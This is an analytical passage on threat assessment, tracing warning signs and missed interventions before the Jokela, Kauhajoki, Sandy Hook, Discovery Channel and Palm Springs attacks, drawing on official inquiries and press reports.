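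Stronger evidence has been hard to get. According to *Student Threat Assessment*, a report to the Justice Department, researchers planned a randomized trial of training for threat assessment teams but could not recruit enough schools, so they compared schools before and after the training instead. By 2019–20, 64 percent of American public schools had a threat assessment team, but Cornell warned in EdSurge's *Schools Are Desperate to Stop Violence. Will These New Guidelines Help?* (2024) that schools mean different things by the term and do not always follow evidence-based methods. Results for the Virginia guidelines therefore do not apply to a school that uses "threat assessment" to mean a stricter form of punishment.

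There is even less evidence for adult lone actors. Meloy and colleagues compared attackers with 23 people of concern who had all been through some form of risk management and had not attacked. But the researchers chose these 23 because they had not attacked, so the group cannot show how often management succeeds. Guldimann and Meloy admit that assessors rarely learn whether a person would have acted without intervention.

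## Three school attackers who wrote of their contempt for humanity: Jokela, Kauhajoki and Sandy Hook

Official inquiries into single attacks can show what happened after someone heard a warning, which figures on how often attackers leak cannot. Investigators use police files, health records and seized computers to trace who knew what and on which day. Finland held inquiries into the school shootings at Jokela in 2007 and Kauhajoki in 2008, and Connecticut and the FBI examined the Sandy Hook shooting of 2012. All three attackers were young men who studied earlier massacres and wrote of their contempt for people in general. The investigators knew how each attack ended, so hindsight affects their work too. But much of what they recorded consists of dates, conversations and decisions, which hindsight distorts less than it does impressions.

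### Jokela, 2007

On 7 November 2007 Pekka-Eric Auvinen, 18, shot dead six fellow students, the school nurse and the head teacher at his school in Jokela, a small town north of Helsinki, and then killed himself. *Jokela School Shooting on 7 November 2007* (2009), a government commission's report published by Finland's Ministry of Justice, reconstructs the months before the attack. It was written to prevent similar attacks and does not address who was to blame.

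| When (2007) | What Auvinen did or said | Who could notice | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Wrote in his diary of an operation against humanity, to be ready by autumn | Probably nobody | Nothing |
| From April | Joined an online group devoted to the Columbine killers | About a dozen members | Discussed school killings with him |
| August to October | Threatened other young people, saying they would die in a "white revolution" | Several of those young people | Told a youth worker, who spoke to him and to the head teacher |
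| October | Applied twice for a gun permit | Local police | Refused the first gun as too powerful and approved a smaller one |
| 2–5 November | Bought a pistol and posted clips of himself shooting | A few friends and anyone online | No known report |
| 5–6 November | Posted a manifesto and hinted that he would go to school armed | Online contacts | One asked for details and got none |
| 7 November, 9:33 am | Uploaded a video of the school and of himself aiming a gun | Anyone on YouTube | No known report before the shooting began at 11:42 |

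Bystanders often fail to report their concerns, but between August and the end of October several young people in Jokela told a youth worker they were worried that Auvinen would harm himself or somebody else. People had always thought he was calm, but now he was frightening others. The youth worker took them seriously and approached Auvinen three times, but Auvinen never mentioned violence. The youth worker also went twice to the head teacher, who already knew what Auvinen had been saying and promised to keep an eye on him. The commission does not mention any call to the police.

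Auvinen was getting a gun while the school was keeping an eye on him. He joined a shooting club in August, the month the youth worker heard the first reports, and police approved his gun permit on 19 October. They had found nothing against him in their registers, and they did not interview him because the rules at the time did not require it. The staff who took his application thought he was extremely well behaved. If the school had called the police during those two months, the officers considering the permit could have learned of the threats.

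His parents saw him withdraw to his room and computer and knew he had taken up shooting, but not that he owned a gun. The previous winter they had asked for a referral to an adolescent psychiatry clinic. The health service refused because it judged his symptoms mild and the clinic had long queues. A school doctor had already put him on an antidepressant for panic and fear of social situations, but nobody drew up a full treatment plan. Once he turned 18 that summer, he could stop the school from contacting his parents about the threats.

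Auvinen gave his most specific hints to people online. The Columbine group was one of more than 200,000 on a Finnish service, and its discussions were legal. On the two nights before the attack he talked at length with one member and implied that he would take his gun to school. He told a Finnish contact that it would soon be time for him to leave and, when asked about his military service, that he did not know whether he would still be alive by then. At about ten that evening he wrote that he would have to think about it. The Islamic State sympathizers Rose and Morrison studied also disclosed their plans mostly to people they thought were on their side. Members of the Columbine group talked admiringly of school killers every day, so they would have had trouble telling a real intention from the usual conversation.

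The commission concluded that Auvinen's behavior had suggested he was planning to kill, but that people had relied on their previous experience to interpret it and had misread it. The school's crisis plan covered bullying, suicidal students and how to calm someone acting aggressively, but the school had no procedure for judging whether a threat was serious. Its student welfare team kept no minutes, and members worked under different confidentiality rules. It also seemed unclear how far such teams could cooperate with the police. Even a report to the police would have met a legal obstacle, since preparing to kill someone was not a crime in Finland. The commission asked the government to consider making it one, and to have internet companies make it easier for users to report suspicious material.

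Auvinen was a misanthrope with revolutionary ideas, but the evidence does not show that he was an antinatalist or an efilist. He sounded as if he wanted humanity gone when he looked forward in his diary to his "attack on humanity" and wore a T-shirt saying that humanity was overrated. However, he told his family in a farewell message that he was acting to make society a better place, which implies that people would remain. In the title of his manifesto he complained that natural selection had turned into "idiocratic selection", which is a grievance about which people prosper. The commission also found that he had come to see violence as an acceptable way of improving things.

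### Kauhajoki, 2008

Less than a year later, on 23 September 2008, Matti Saari, a 22-year-old student, killed nine fellow students and a teacher at a polytechnic in Kauhajoki, in western Finland, and then killed himself. A second commission investigated, and Finland's Ministry of Justice again published the report, *Kauhajoki School Shooting on 23 September 2008* (2010). This time a member of the public had reported Saari, police had watched his videos, and a senior officer had questioned him the day before the attack.

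Saari had been hinting at an attack for two years. In 2006 he showed a friend a clip about school shootings and said he wanted to do something similar. Three months after Jokela he told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his school and start shooting, and she thought he was joking. On a study trip to Hungary in the spring of 2008, fellow students wrote to a teacher about his drinking, his playing with a knife, his references to suicide and his admiration for the Jokela shootings. Staff at the Hungarian school dealt with the problems, which seemed to go away, and nobody raised them again in Finland.

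That August he traveled to Jokela and photographed the school. He combed his hair back and began wearing a black leather jacket, as Auvinen had done, and staff at the shop where he bought ammunition called him a copycat. At a student party six days before the attack he talked about school shootings and repeatedly told a woman who had rejected him that she would be sorry. His friends knew about the gun and told him it worried them, but never told an adult. The commission calls this the "code of silence", a term it borrows from the FBI. It also notes that in most of the school attacks prevented in the United States, the tip came from a young person.

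The police had their own doubts about Saari before any tip reached them. He applied for a pistol permit in June, and the detective chief inspector in Kauhajoki granted it after interviewing him on 7 August. When Saari brought the new pistol in for inspection on 2 September, he giggled and snuffled in a way that bothered the policeman on duty. The policeman saw that an experienced colleague had granted the permit and did not pursue the matter. But later that day he told others in the department that he hoped Saari was not the next school killer.

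#### The tip and the interview

The tip came about by chance, through a grave candle that turned out to have nothing to do with Saari. On the morning of Friday, 19 September, a municipal park worker noticed the lit candle near the town's upper secondary school. It bothered him, and because he remembered that Auvinen had posted videos, he went home at lunch and searched online for the town's name and a grave candle. He found a clip, less than 12 hours old, of a young man firing a pistol. He told the school caretaker, who went straight to the police.

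The police reacted quickly at first. A sergeant in Kauhajoki called the deputy police commissioner on duty in Seinäjoki, who watched the videos, saw the resemblance to Auvinen's, and ordered his staff to find Saari and take the gun away. About an hour later, officers reported that nobody was at Saari's home. The deputy commissioner decided against entering the house and left the matter to the Kauhajoki officers for Monday. Saari had written online that he would spend the weekend in Pyhäjärvi, where he used to live, but the commission describes no attempt to find him there. Saari spent much of the weekend drunk and asked strangers in the street whether humanity was overrated, the slogan on Auvinen's T-shirt.

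On Monday morning the Kauhajoki officers went over the videos, the permit papers and their colleague's impression from the inspection. The detective chief inspector, apparently the man who had granted the permit six weeks earlier, telephoned Saari, who came in immediately. Saari truthfully denied leaving the candle. He also said that the same website had many other shooting videos, which was presumably true. The inspector gave him a verbal warning and let him keep the pistol. He later explained that he had found no legal grounds for a written warning or for taking the gun.

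Finnish law gave the police ways to take Saari's gun. They had to take temporary possession of a gun if they had reasonable grounds to suspect misuse, and any policeman had to remove one if he saw an apparent risk of misuse. Neither rule required a crime. Revoking the permit for good required more, such as an offense that showed Saari to be unsuitable or a breach of the permit's terms. The deputy commissioner and the detective chief inspector had the same law and largely the same videos but came to opposite conclusions about whether the videos showed a risk of misuse.

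The police could also ask other authorities about a permit holder's health if they had grounds to doubt that he still qualified. The commission's account of the Monday meeting mentions no such inquiry. An inquiry might have revealed that Saari had broken off his military service in 2006 with suicidal thoughts and anxiety attacks, and that he was in treatment for depression. He had postponed an appointment with his nurse that was due on the Friday the tip came in. Neither the adults close to him nor the health staff at his school knew he was in treatment.

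The inspector's main error was that he seems to have presumed Saari was not a real threat and asked whether the videos proved anything. Saari had a gun, so under Fein and Vossekuil's rule the inspector should have presumed that the threat was real. Saari's own statements could not settle the question, and nobody appears to have called his family, friends, college or nurse before the decision. If someone had called his half-sister, they might have learned of the remark about shooting at his school. The inspector had also approved the gun himself, so he would have had to reverse his own decision.

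The case may have looked ordinary on Monday morning. In the eleven months or so between the two attacks, Finnish police granted 7,525 handgun permits. Many of the owners were presumably young men who enjoyed filming themselves at a range, and Saari arrived promptly and had no convictions for violence. The police did not know about his worst remarks to friends, and the plainest evidence did not yet exist. That evening he filmed himself outside the college saying that he would kill a lot of people there the next day, but he deleted the video and apparently never showed it to anyone. On Tuesday, about an hour before he left for the college, he uploaded a set of files titled "Massacre in Kauhajoki" to a site that only people with the link could use. Still, the police were suspicious enough of Saari that, within five minutes of the alarm, officers driving to the college were already guessing that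 he was the gunman.

Saari's views are harder to reconstruct than Auvinen's. He left two messages saying he was motivated by hatred of people and revenge for bullying. He also said he had been planning the attack since 2002, though investigators found no concrete evidence of planning that far back. People who knew him described no particular social views. He seems to have taken his contempt for humanity largely from Auvinen, along with the jacket, the poses and the slogan. Meloy and his colleagues would class this imitation as identification, and it gave the police better evidence of the danger than any opinion he expressed.

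#### What Finland changed

Police approved Auvinen's gun permit on 19 October 2007 without interviewing him. Three days earlier, and three weeks before the Jokela attack, the Interior Ministry had issued instructions that made an interview compulsory for first-time and handgun applicants, but they had not yet taken effect. Saari was interviewed under the new procedure and still got his permit, which suggests that an interview with one officer is a weak safeguard against someone who can behave well for half an hour.

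Finland Abroad's *Nation shocked by Kauhajoki school shootings* describes stricter rules that police received about a week after the attack. The rules barred anyone from buying a handgun as a first weapon and required a doctor's statement on the applicant's mental state and an interview by at least two officers. By early 2009, according to the Ministry of Justice's Jokela report, applicants also had to show at least a year of recreational shooting, and a first handgun permit lasted at most three years. Saari would probably have failed to meet several of these requirements. The pistol was his first gun, he had paid for range access less than five months before he applied, and a doctor who examined him properly would have learned about his depression and suicidal thoughts.

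The Kauhajoki commission wanted to go further and outlaw guns that can fire many shots in a very short time, although one dissenting opinion is attached to its report. JURIST's *Finland government commission proposes semiautomatic handgun ban* (2010) reported that the ban would affect more than 200,000 handguns in a country of 5.3 million people. The commission also proposed raising the minimum age for owning a handgun from 15 to 20, making permits temporary and requiring two years of shooting practice. Parliament did not adopt the ban.

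The national police command also ordered daily monitoring of the internet for threats against schools, and Parliament gave the police €881,500 for 2009, enough to hire ten people. Monitoring might have helped at Jokela, where Auvinen posted clips of himself shooting two days before he attacked. It would have added little at Kauhajoki, because a park worker using a search engine had found the latest video within 12 hours and the police had four days to act on it.

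### Sandy Hook, 2012

On 14 December 2012 Adam Lanza, who was 20, shot his mother at their home in Newtown, Connecticut. He then killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School, which he had once attended, before killing himself. He used guns that his mother had bought legally. Stephen Sedensky, the state's attorney responsible for the criminal investigation, reported in 2013 that he could not establish a motive and that investigators had found no evidence that Lanza had told anyone he intended to commit such a crime.

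A seventh-grade teacher remembered that he wrote about battles, destruction and war far more than other boys did, and that the violence in his essays was disturbing. Such essays would count as leakage only under O'Toole's looser definition.

Connecticut's Office of the Child Advocate, a state agency that reviews how public services treat children, examined the attacker's school and medical records for *Shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School* (2014). It found that specialists at Yale had evaluated him in 2006, when he was 14, and urged extensive support at school and continuing treatment. They also warned against simply accommodating his fears. His family and the school largely did so anyway, letting him study at home and withdraw further. The Child Advocate described this as a series of missed chances to treat a very ill boy, but did not conclude that they led directly to the massacre.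 Most of what its staff found was reason for concern about his health, and very little of it pointed to violence.

In his last years he lived mostly in his room and did much of his socializing online, among people who shared his interest in mass murder. A woman who had corresponded with him for more than two years told the FBI that he was obsessed with mass killings, kept a detailed spreadsheet of them, took a bleak view of life and thought of death as an escape. The bureau's behavioral analysts concluded that he had not suddenly snapped, and that he may have begun contemplating the attack as early as March 2011. His online acquaintances therefore probably saw fixation, and perhaps identification, but those signs would have stood out less in a group whose members all studied massacres than they would have elsewhere.

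The files that the FBI released in 2017 also include a report of a much more direct warning. A man told agents that in 2008 he had informed Newtown police that Lanza planned to kill his mother and children at Sandy Hook. He said they answered that the guns were the mother's and that they could do nothing. If he was right, the police knew of a named target four years in advance and did not follow up. But he gave this account after the massacre, when everyone in Newtown knew who the victims were, and it conflicts with Sedensky's finding that Lanza had told nobody. It would also mean that Lanza had the idea about three years before the earliest evidence of it that the FBI's analysts found.

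If the police had received such a report, they would have had more options than the man says they described to him. Since 1999, Connecticut had allowed police to ask a judge for a warrant to remove guns from a person who posed an imminent risk to himself or others, though it is doubtful that this would have covered guns owned by Lanza's mother. They could at least have talked to her about locking the guns away, and talked to his school and doctors. Lanza was about 16, and a team that reassessed him every few months would have seen him getting worse.

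In writings that Connecticut authorities made public in 2018, Lanza described feeling nothing but scorn for humanity, but a misanthrope may only want to be left alone. The main evidence that he favored extinction is a set of audio recordings that surfaced online in 2021, to which the Palm Springs bomber later linked. The speaker, widely believed to be Lanza, attacks culture as something adults force on children and is at times hostile to life itself. The official inquiries were complete before the recordings surfaced and did not use them to explain the attack. The recordings suggest that Lanza was interested in ideas close to antinatalism and promortalism. They do not show that he killed children to hasten extinction or to spare them suffering, so Sedensky's finding that the motive is unknown still stands.

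### Where each warning stopped

At Jokela, several reports went from frightened teenagers to a youth worker and then to a head teacher, but did not reach the police. At Kauhajoki, the police received a report and misjudged it. At Sandy Hook, the early report that was supposedly never followed up may not have been made at all. Without it, the case is closer to Jokela's, with many people worried about a young man's health and nobody piecing together that he was dangerous.

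The three cases call for different remedies. A school like Jokela's needs a rule for when to call the police and someone responsible for asking about guns. At Kauhajoki, the police needed to hold Saari's pistol for a week while they made a few phone calls and got a second opinion; better reporting would have changed nothing. If Saari had been a harmless target shooter, a week without his gun would have been a minor inconvenience. At Sandy Hook, any useful intervention would have had to be treatment that began years earlier and continued after the boy and his mother had stopped asking for it.

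Contempt for humanity did little to identify the attacker in any of the three cases. Auvinen's schoolmates worried because he threatened them, and the deputy police commissioner in Seinäjoki wanted to take Saari's gun away because his videos looked like Auvinen's. Saari asked strangers whether humanity was overrated, which would have meant little coming from anyone else. It was alarming because he was repeating the slogan of Auvinen, who had killed eight people, and because he dressed like Auvinen and owned a pistol.

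## The Discovery Channel hostage-taking, 2010: an attacker whose views were public for years

On 1 September 2010, James Jae Lee, 43, walked into the Maryland headquarters of the cable broadcaster Discovery Communications with homemade bombs strapped to his body and took three men hostage. For more than two years he had argued in public that people should stop having children and that Discovery should tell them so. The company's security staff knew him, the county police had arrested him outside the building in 2008, and a court order requiring him to stay away from it had expired two weeks before the attack.

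### The campaign and the court case

James Lee's sister-in-law said he became angry and very emotional after two people close to him died in 2002 (Goldman, Ferran and colleagues, 2010, *Discovery Gunman James Lee's Sordid Past as a Human Smuggler*). The next year a federal court in California sentenced him to 18 months in prison for smuggling people across the Mexican border. He wrote to the judge that his life was a nightmare.

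By 2006 he was trying to start an environmental group in San Diego. He took many of his ideas from the novels of Daniel Quinn, in which a telepathic gorilla criticizes human society. He also wanted to make television, and his quarrel with Discovery was personal as well as ecological. According to TheWrap's *Police Shoot, Kill Discovery HQ Gunman; 3 Hostages Freed*, he complained online that the company had rejected all the ideas he sent it for programs about saving the planet and would not listen.

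In February 2008 he bought a newspaper advertisement claiming that Discovery's environmental programs did more harm than good, and called a week of protests outside its building. He paid homeless people to carry signs. On 21 February he threw handfuls of cash into the air, people scrambled for it, and police arrested him for disorderly conduct. They found more than $20,000 on him.

Lee spent two weeks in jail, and a magistrate ordered a medical evaluation. Dishneau and Brumfield (2010) report that the doctors were assessing his competency to stand trial, meaning whether he could understand the case and take part in his own defense. Nobody appears to have assessed how likely he was to become violent. Lee later said that he had told the psychiatrists his idea for saving the planet and that they had found nothing wrong with him. Even if that is accurate, it has little bearing on whether he was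 dangerous.

He defended himself at his trial and lost. Reports of the sentence conflict. Fox News reports a $500 fine, six months' probation and an order to stay at least 500 feet from the building, while TheWrap reports a mostly suspended jail term, two years' probation and a distance of 200 feet. The county's chief prosecutor gave the distance as 500 feet and said that probation had ended two weeks before the attack. Neither probation period, counted from the sentence in March 2008, would have lasted until August 2010. Washington Examiner's *Police* (2010) may explain the difference, since it reports that a judge extended the order to stay away and that it expired on 18 August 2010.

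### Fewer births or more deaths

Lee's website listed 11 demands, which he seems to have posted on 17 July 2010. The Washington Times (2010) quotes his demand that every program encouraging births should promote sterilization and infertility instead. He particularly disliked shows about large families, such as "19 Kids and Counting". He also wanted Discovery to stop glorifying weapons and to look for ways to end immigration.

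Lee had made some of the same demands in court in 2008, but his approach had hardened by 2010. In 2008 he offered property in Hawaii as a prize for the best idea for a television show about saving the planet. In 2010, according to CBS News' *Who was Suspected Discovery Gunman James Lee?*, he told Discovery that it was obliged to broadcast his message and asked for proof that it was doing so.

In his list, Lee demanded that people stop having children, but not that anyone die. In a passage that AFRO quotes, he wrote that saving wildlife meant "decreasing the Human population", and explained that this meant stopping people from having babies. That goal did not require killing anyone, and he was asking for it to be pursued by persuasion, which a television company could do.

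Lee's conclusion resembles antinatalism, but he objected to births because of the damage people do to other species, not because of Benatar's asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He was not an efilist either, because he wanted lions, beetles and squirrels to go on living. In more hostile lines, he wrote that the planet does not need humans, and he told people to "get hell off the planet" if they rejected the obligation. An assessor who read that would have had reason to look further into him. However, these lines were abuse rather than a plan, because they included no victim, method or date.

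### The hostage-taking

Lee entered the lobby at about 1 p.m. and held a security guard and two employees there for nearly four hours. About 1,900 people worked in the building, and around 100 children were in its day care center. Almost everyone else got out safely while he talked to police negotiators. When two hostages ran for the door, officers heard a pop, saw Lee holding what looked like a handgun, and shot him dead. The hostages were unhurt. Lee's bombs were real, but WTOP's *4 explosive devices detonated at Discovery gunman's home* (2010) reports that his two guns were starter pistols, which cannot fire bullets.

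Lee's hatred of people made him hard to negotiate with. In Police1's *Lessons learned from the hostage incident at Discovery Channel*, a police detective trained in hostage negotiation explains that negotiators normally try to make a hostage-taker see his captives as human, for instance by mentioning their children, but Lee held having children against them. Press Herald reports that he called the hostages parasites and repeatedly said he was willing to kill himself and take them with him.

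Killing three men would not have measurably reduced the population, and Lee's demands had not called for it. He told the negotiators that he wanted to air his grievances on a Discovery program, which is consistent with his years of complaints that nobody listened. The detective doubts that this was his whole motive, because Lee seemed less interested in using the hostages to bargain than in making them examples of what was wrong with humanity. Whatever his main purpose, the violence seems to have come at least as much from desperation and a wish to be heard as from his views on births.

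### The eight warning behaviors

Meloy and his colleagues published the standard list of eight warning behaviors in 2012, so no assessor could have used it in 2010. Applied to the case now, the list gives the following results.

| Warning behavior | Mark | Evidence | Could anyone see it before the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Present | Prepared bombs for weeks; marked 1 September as "The End" on his computer calendar | Probably not |
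| Fixation | Present | Wrote in 2008 that he could think about nothing else | Yes, online |
| Identification | Present, but weak | Called himself "World Guardian"; wore a military-style uniform | Yes |
| Novel aggression | Unknown | Tore up a preacher's picture of Jesus on a bus; no known violence against a person | Only people on the bus |
| Energy burst | Unknown | Posted new demands in July and prepared bombs in August; little record of his earlier activity for comparison | Only the demands |
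| Leakage | Unknown | No known statement that he would use force | Not known |
| Last resort | Present | "The End"; told negotiators he had nothing else to live for | Not clearly |
| Directly communicated threat | Absent | Made demands with no stated penalty; threatened people only once the attack had begun | Does not apply |

Lee came closest to leakage in a December 2008 blog post, in which he wrote that he was "ready to go all the way" with his venture. O'Toole's looser definition would cover this, but the narrow one would not, because the post mentions no harm to anyone and he may have meant another round of protests. He wrote it 21 months before the attack. NBC Washington's *Alleged Discovery Gunman Had Extremist Background* mentions secretive plans for action on a MySpace page in 2006, but it gives no details and does not confirm that the page was his.

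Reporters who read his writings after the attack quoted plenty of contempt for humanity but no plan to use force. None of the relatives, neighbors and acquaintances they interviewed said he had told them of one. He may have told someone who never came forward, so it is unknown whether leakage occurred. A direct threat is easier to rule out because it would have gone to Discovery or the police, and both spoke at length about his protests after the attack without mentioning one.

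The bus incident also shows how late some evidence can emerge. Fox News' *Police* quotes Christopher Ekakoro, a local man who was handing out pictures of Jesus when Lee took offense and tore one up. This happened after Lee's probation ended. Ekakoro had little reason to report a rude stranger to the police, and he described the incident to reporters only after Lee was dead.

In the summer of 2010, an assessor could therefore have been sure that Lee showed fixation, but could only tentatively have concluded that he showed identification. Under the rule of thumb for TRAP-18, a single warning behavior is enough for active management, so Lee would have qualified in 2008. In Meloy and colleagues' comparison, however, pathway and last resort distinguished attackers from other people of concern, while fixation did not. The clearest evidence of pathway and last resort in Lee's case was in the room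 he rented.

### A known man with lawful opinions

Discovery and the police already knew about Lee, whereas the police at Jokela never received the teenagers' reports. Fox News' *Bomb was big risk with Discovery Channel gunman* reports that Discovery's staff gave police a thick file on Lee within an hour of his arrival. But very little in his public record gave anyone a reason to act. American law protects opinions like his. His offense against Discovery was minor, and the judge who sentenced him for it called the protest foolish. His smuggling conviction was more serious, but it was seven years old and involved no known violence.

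He also had hardly anyone close enough to notice a change. Relatives disagree about when he broke off contact, but he had done so by 2008. A neighbor thought he seemed bitter but knew little else about him, except that he fed peanut butter to squirrels. In NBC San Diego's *Details Emerge About Discovery Building Suspect*, a woman who had known him in 2007 recalled a kind, awkward man who offered to help with her baby, and was certain he would not hurt anybody. His brother-in-law described outbursts and erratic behavior, but he said this during the siege, when such behavior was easy to remember.

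### When the order lapsed

The order's expiry date was known in advance and was an obvious time to review the case. Until 18 August, police could act against Lee just for coming too close to the building, but from the next day he had the same right as anyone else to stand outside it. It is unclear whether he was waiting for the order to expire. He attacked only two weeks later, but a man who expected to die had little reason to fear the penalty for breaking a court order.

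A threat assessment team would have needed no legal authority to read Lee's website, look up the court record and ask Discovery what was in its file. The best time to start would have been late July, about a month before the order ended. The team would have found his new demands within days of their posting, and probably before he started work on the bombs. In the telephone call that Next TV's *NBC News Producer Talked To Discovery Gunman During Standoff* transcribes, Lee said he had been working on them for three weeks or a month, so he started between about 1 and 11 August. He was also still on probation in late July, so a court had some authority over him then.

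Warning the company would have been nearly as simple, since the police needed only to tell Discovery when the order ended. Discovery could then have banned Lee from its property by letter, without going to a judge, and called the police if he came in, though it could not have kept him off the public sidewalk. A letter alone would not have stopped a man prepared to die. Discovery's guards were unarmed and it treated the lobby as a public space, but the warning might have led it to put a guard or a locked door between the street and the lobby.

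Police could also have visited him. An officer may ask to talk to anyone without suspecting a crime, although the person may refuse. Lee would probably have talked, since he picked up the phone at once for both the NBC producer and the negotiators. By mid-August, an officer visiting his room might have seen the bombs, which would have been grounds for an arrest. If Lee had kept the door shut, the officer would have needed a warrant to search, and angry opinions about babies would not have justified one. The police would also have had to find him. They thought he might be homeless, and learned where he lived only when the owner of the house called them after the attack.

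The visitor could have asked what Lee wanted from Discovery and whether a meeting would help. The company's executives agreed to speak to him during the siege, but by then he didn't trust the offer. The same offer in July might have eased his sense that nobody listened. It might also have taught him that pestering the company worked, so a team would have had to weigh that risk.

Any more forceful step required new conduct by Lee. A judge could not simply renew the conditions of his probation once it had ended, and Maryland's civil protective orders depend on a recent act such as an assault, harassment or trespass. Police needed reason to believe that Lee had a mental disorder and was a danger to himself or others before they could seek an emergency psychiatric evaluation. His posts were weak evidence of either, and he could have pointed to the 2008 evaluation.

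The 2010 accounts of the attack do not mention any review by the police or the company that August. Most people whose stay-away orders expire never attack anyone, and visiting all of them would waste time and antagonize some who had moved on. A team could instead spend an hour or two reading what each person has published since being sentenced, and visit only those who, like Lee, have recently become more demanding towards the same target.

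## Palm Springs, 2025: the bombing of a fertility clinic

On Saturday, 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old from Twentynine Palms, California, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and detonated it. No agency had been tracking him, whereas police had arrested James Lee outside Discovery's building two years before he took hostages there. The explosion killed Bartkus, injured four other people and wrecked the clinic, which was closed for the weekend. No staff were hurt, and the clinic's embryos survived. *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* (Straight Arrow News) puts the damage at $6 million to $12 million. *Planning Commission approves permit to rebuild fertility clinic damaged in Palm Springs* (Reyes and Lawson, 2026) describes plans for a new building with a guardhouse and a seven-foot barrier.

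Seventeen days after the bombing, FBI agents arrested a second man, Daniel Park, 32, of Kent, near Seattle, when he landed in New York from Poland. The criminal complaint, summarized in the Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, alleges that Park shared Bartkus's beliefs, sent him large quantities of a chemical with uses in explosives, and stayed with him for two weeks. Park died in federal custody on 24 June, before any trial, so no court tested these allegations. The public account of his role comes from an FBI agent's affidavit and officials' remarks to reporters. Robles (2025), in *El 2025 estuvo marcado por el crimen en el Valle de Coachella*, reported at the end of the year that the FBI's terrorism investigation was still open.

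Bartkus left a website and a 30-minute recording, and his father thought the voice was his son's. The speaker said he was angry that he existed and that nobody had got his consent to bring him here. Many antinatalists make this argument from consent, which is separate from Benatar's argument about pain and pleasure. The speaker also called in vitro fertilization (IVF) the epitome of "pro-life ideology". He seems to have meant the belief that life is worth creating, since the clinic did not perform abortions. Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, adds that Bartkus wanted attention for efilism and complained that social media companies were censoring it.

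### The signals in order

Some of the signals below were public online, but only a relative or a company could have noticed others. The entries about Park are allegations.

| When | Signal | Who could see it before the attack | What kind of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2016 | Park's antinatalist posts on Reddit | Anyone | Neither leakage nor preparation |
| By 2019 | First videos on a YouTube channel linked to Bartkus, several of which appear to show tests of explosives | Anyone | Preparation or a hobby |
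| October 2022 to May 2025 | Park's chemical purchases | The sellers | Preparation |
| By mid-2024 | The two men, who had apparently met in online forums, visit each other | Relatives | Neither |
| January 2025 | Park ships the chemical to Bartkus | Carriers; perhaps relatives | Preparation |
| 22 January | Bartkus asks an AI chatbot about powerful explosions | Possibly the company running it; investigators found the records later | Preparation |
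| 25 January to 8 February | Park's visit and the "experiments" in the garage | Bartkus's relatives | Preparation |
| March | Park looks for people to join protests | Anyone | Neither |
| April | Death of Bartkus's friend Sophie Tinney, with whom he reportedly had a pact | Friends and readers of his posts could know of the death; it is unclear who knew of the pact | Neither, but a sign of suicide risk |
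| 5 to 15 May | Posts on a suicide forum | Readers of the forum | Close to leakage |
| Days before the attack | Park pays for more of the chemical | The seller | Preparation |
| By 17 May | Website with a manifesto, a countdown and the recording | Unclear | Leakage, if anyone could open it beforehand |

#### Posts and purchases

*Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) gives the fullest account of Park's posts. In 2016 he wrote about recruiting others to antinatalism, which he found hopeful, and remarked that death was always an option for people who were lost and distraught. His relatives told investigators that he had made promortalist statements since high school. The remark about death is callous, but it concerns suicide and conveys no intent to harm anyone. A police officer who read it in 2016 would have had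 no grounds to act and no reason to expect a bombing nine years later.

In March 2025, about a month after his stay in Twentynine Palms, Park asked on the same forum whether antinatalists in or near Washington State wanted to start protests or meet in person. Nobody replied publicly. Akil Davis, who headed the FBI's Los Angeles office, said Park's posts showed he was trying to recruit people. That may be right, but a protest is lawful, and the post could equally suggest Park was still interested in peaceful campaigning.

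The purchases are more serious because they were physical steps. They began in October 2022, well over a year before the earliest visits that relatives described to investigators. Either the two men already knew each other by then, or Park started buying for reasons unrelated to Bartkus. The sellers could see that a man in a Seattle suburb was buying a product with ordinary uses, but they could not see what he wrote on Reddit or who he sent the packages to. According to Ding and colleagues, an analysis of the blast site showed that his supplies could have been used in the bomb but did not establish that they were.

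#### The chatbot and the garage

Three days before Park arrived in January, Bartkus asked an AI chatbot how to make powerful explosions. In its summary, the Justice Department does not name the chatbot company or say whether the chatbot answered or anyone at the company noticed the conversation. The questions were preparation rather than leakage because, as officials describe them, they expressed no intent to hurt anyone. Bartkus had also built rockets for years, and a hobbyist might ask something similar out of curiosity. An employee who read the conversation would not have known that a friend in Washington State was sending him chemicals, and a seller who wondered about Park's purchases would not have known about the conversation.

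Bartkus's relatives were better placed than either company, because they knew that the two men were "running experiments" in the detached garage, where agents later found lab equipment and large amounts of chemicals. According to Ding and colleagues, the family raised no concerns with officials. His father told *The New York Times* that as a boy Bartkus had tinkered with model rockets, smoke bombs and stink bombs, though not with actual explosives, so the family may have seen the experiments as more of the same. There is no report that he told his relatives he wanted to hurt anyone.

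Even so, the experiments were probably the best chance to stop him. An officer who learned that two adults were experimenting with chemicals in a home garage could have asked what they were making and why, even without knowing about efilism. The visit also ended more than three months before the attack, which would have given a threat assessment team time to interview both men and their families. It is not publicly known how much of the material was already in the garage by then.

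Strangers could see some of the same activity online. ABC News (2025) examined an archived copy of a YouTube channel apparently belonging to Bartkus, with videos going back at least six years. Several seem to show tests of homemade explosive devices, and others suggest an interest in radioactive minerals. YouTube removed the channel after the bombing. The older videos probably reflect a hobby, since no evidence has emerged that he was planning an attack six years in advance. Still, anyone who found them could have reported the danger to him and his neighbors without guessing at a motive.

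#### The last month

In April, Bartkus's friend Sophie Tinney died in Washington State. Prosecutors charged her boyfriend with murder and told the court that she might have persuaded him to kill her. According to the Long Beach Post, a social media account linked to Tinney described its owner as an efilist. Bartkus wrote on his website that she was his best friend, and the two had reportedly agreed that if one died, the other would soon follow. Bartkus's father told the Long Beach Post that his son had visited her in the weeks before her death, but he hadn't seen his son for about a decade and had presumably heard this from someone else.

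Once Tinney was dead, anyone who knew of the pact had an urgent reason to get Bartkus help, whether or not he was a danger to other people. The people who could have connected the pact with Tinney's death were probably friends who shared the ideas behind it, that life is a harm and death a release, and some of them may have thought his suicide was his own business.

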